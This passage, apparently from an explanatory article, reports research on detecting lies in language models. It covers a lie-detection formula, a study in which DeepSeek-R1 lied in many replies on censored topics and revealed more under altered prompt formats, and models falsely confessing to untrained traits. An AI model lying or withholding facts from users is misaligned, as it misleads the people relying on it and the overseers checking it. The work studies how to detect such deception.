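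But the formula still rated lying as unlikely when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, so it was not simply detecting falsehood. It also worked to some extent with nonsense questions, which have no true answer to lie about. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they do not know why.

Changing the form of the question can also bring out information that a model normally withholds. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested Chinese models on subjects they are trained to censor. In ordinary chat, 38% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained lies, and it mentioned 15% of the relevant facts. When the researchers put example answers before the question, lies fell to 13% of replies and the share of facts mentioned rose to 74%. When the model continued a plain text instead of replying as an assistant, the figures were 6% and 62%.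 Police interviewers have no equivalent of this second method, because they cannot make a suspect stop acting as an interviewee.

### False confessions by models

A confession is useful only if honest people, or honest models, rarely make one. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B confessed in 31 of 160 answers (19%), and two of Alibaba's Qwen models together confessed in 5 of 320 (2%).

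Some of these confessions may have been accurate, since language models sometimes invent citations without being trained to. If they were all false, though, a confession from Llama would be weak evidence. Suppose one model in ten had been trained to have such a trait and always confessed to it, while 19% of the others also confessed. Only about 37% of the confessions would come from models with the trait, compared with about 88% at the Qwen models' rate of false confession. An investigator would therefore need to know how often a particular model confesses falsely before relying on what it admits.
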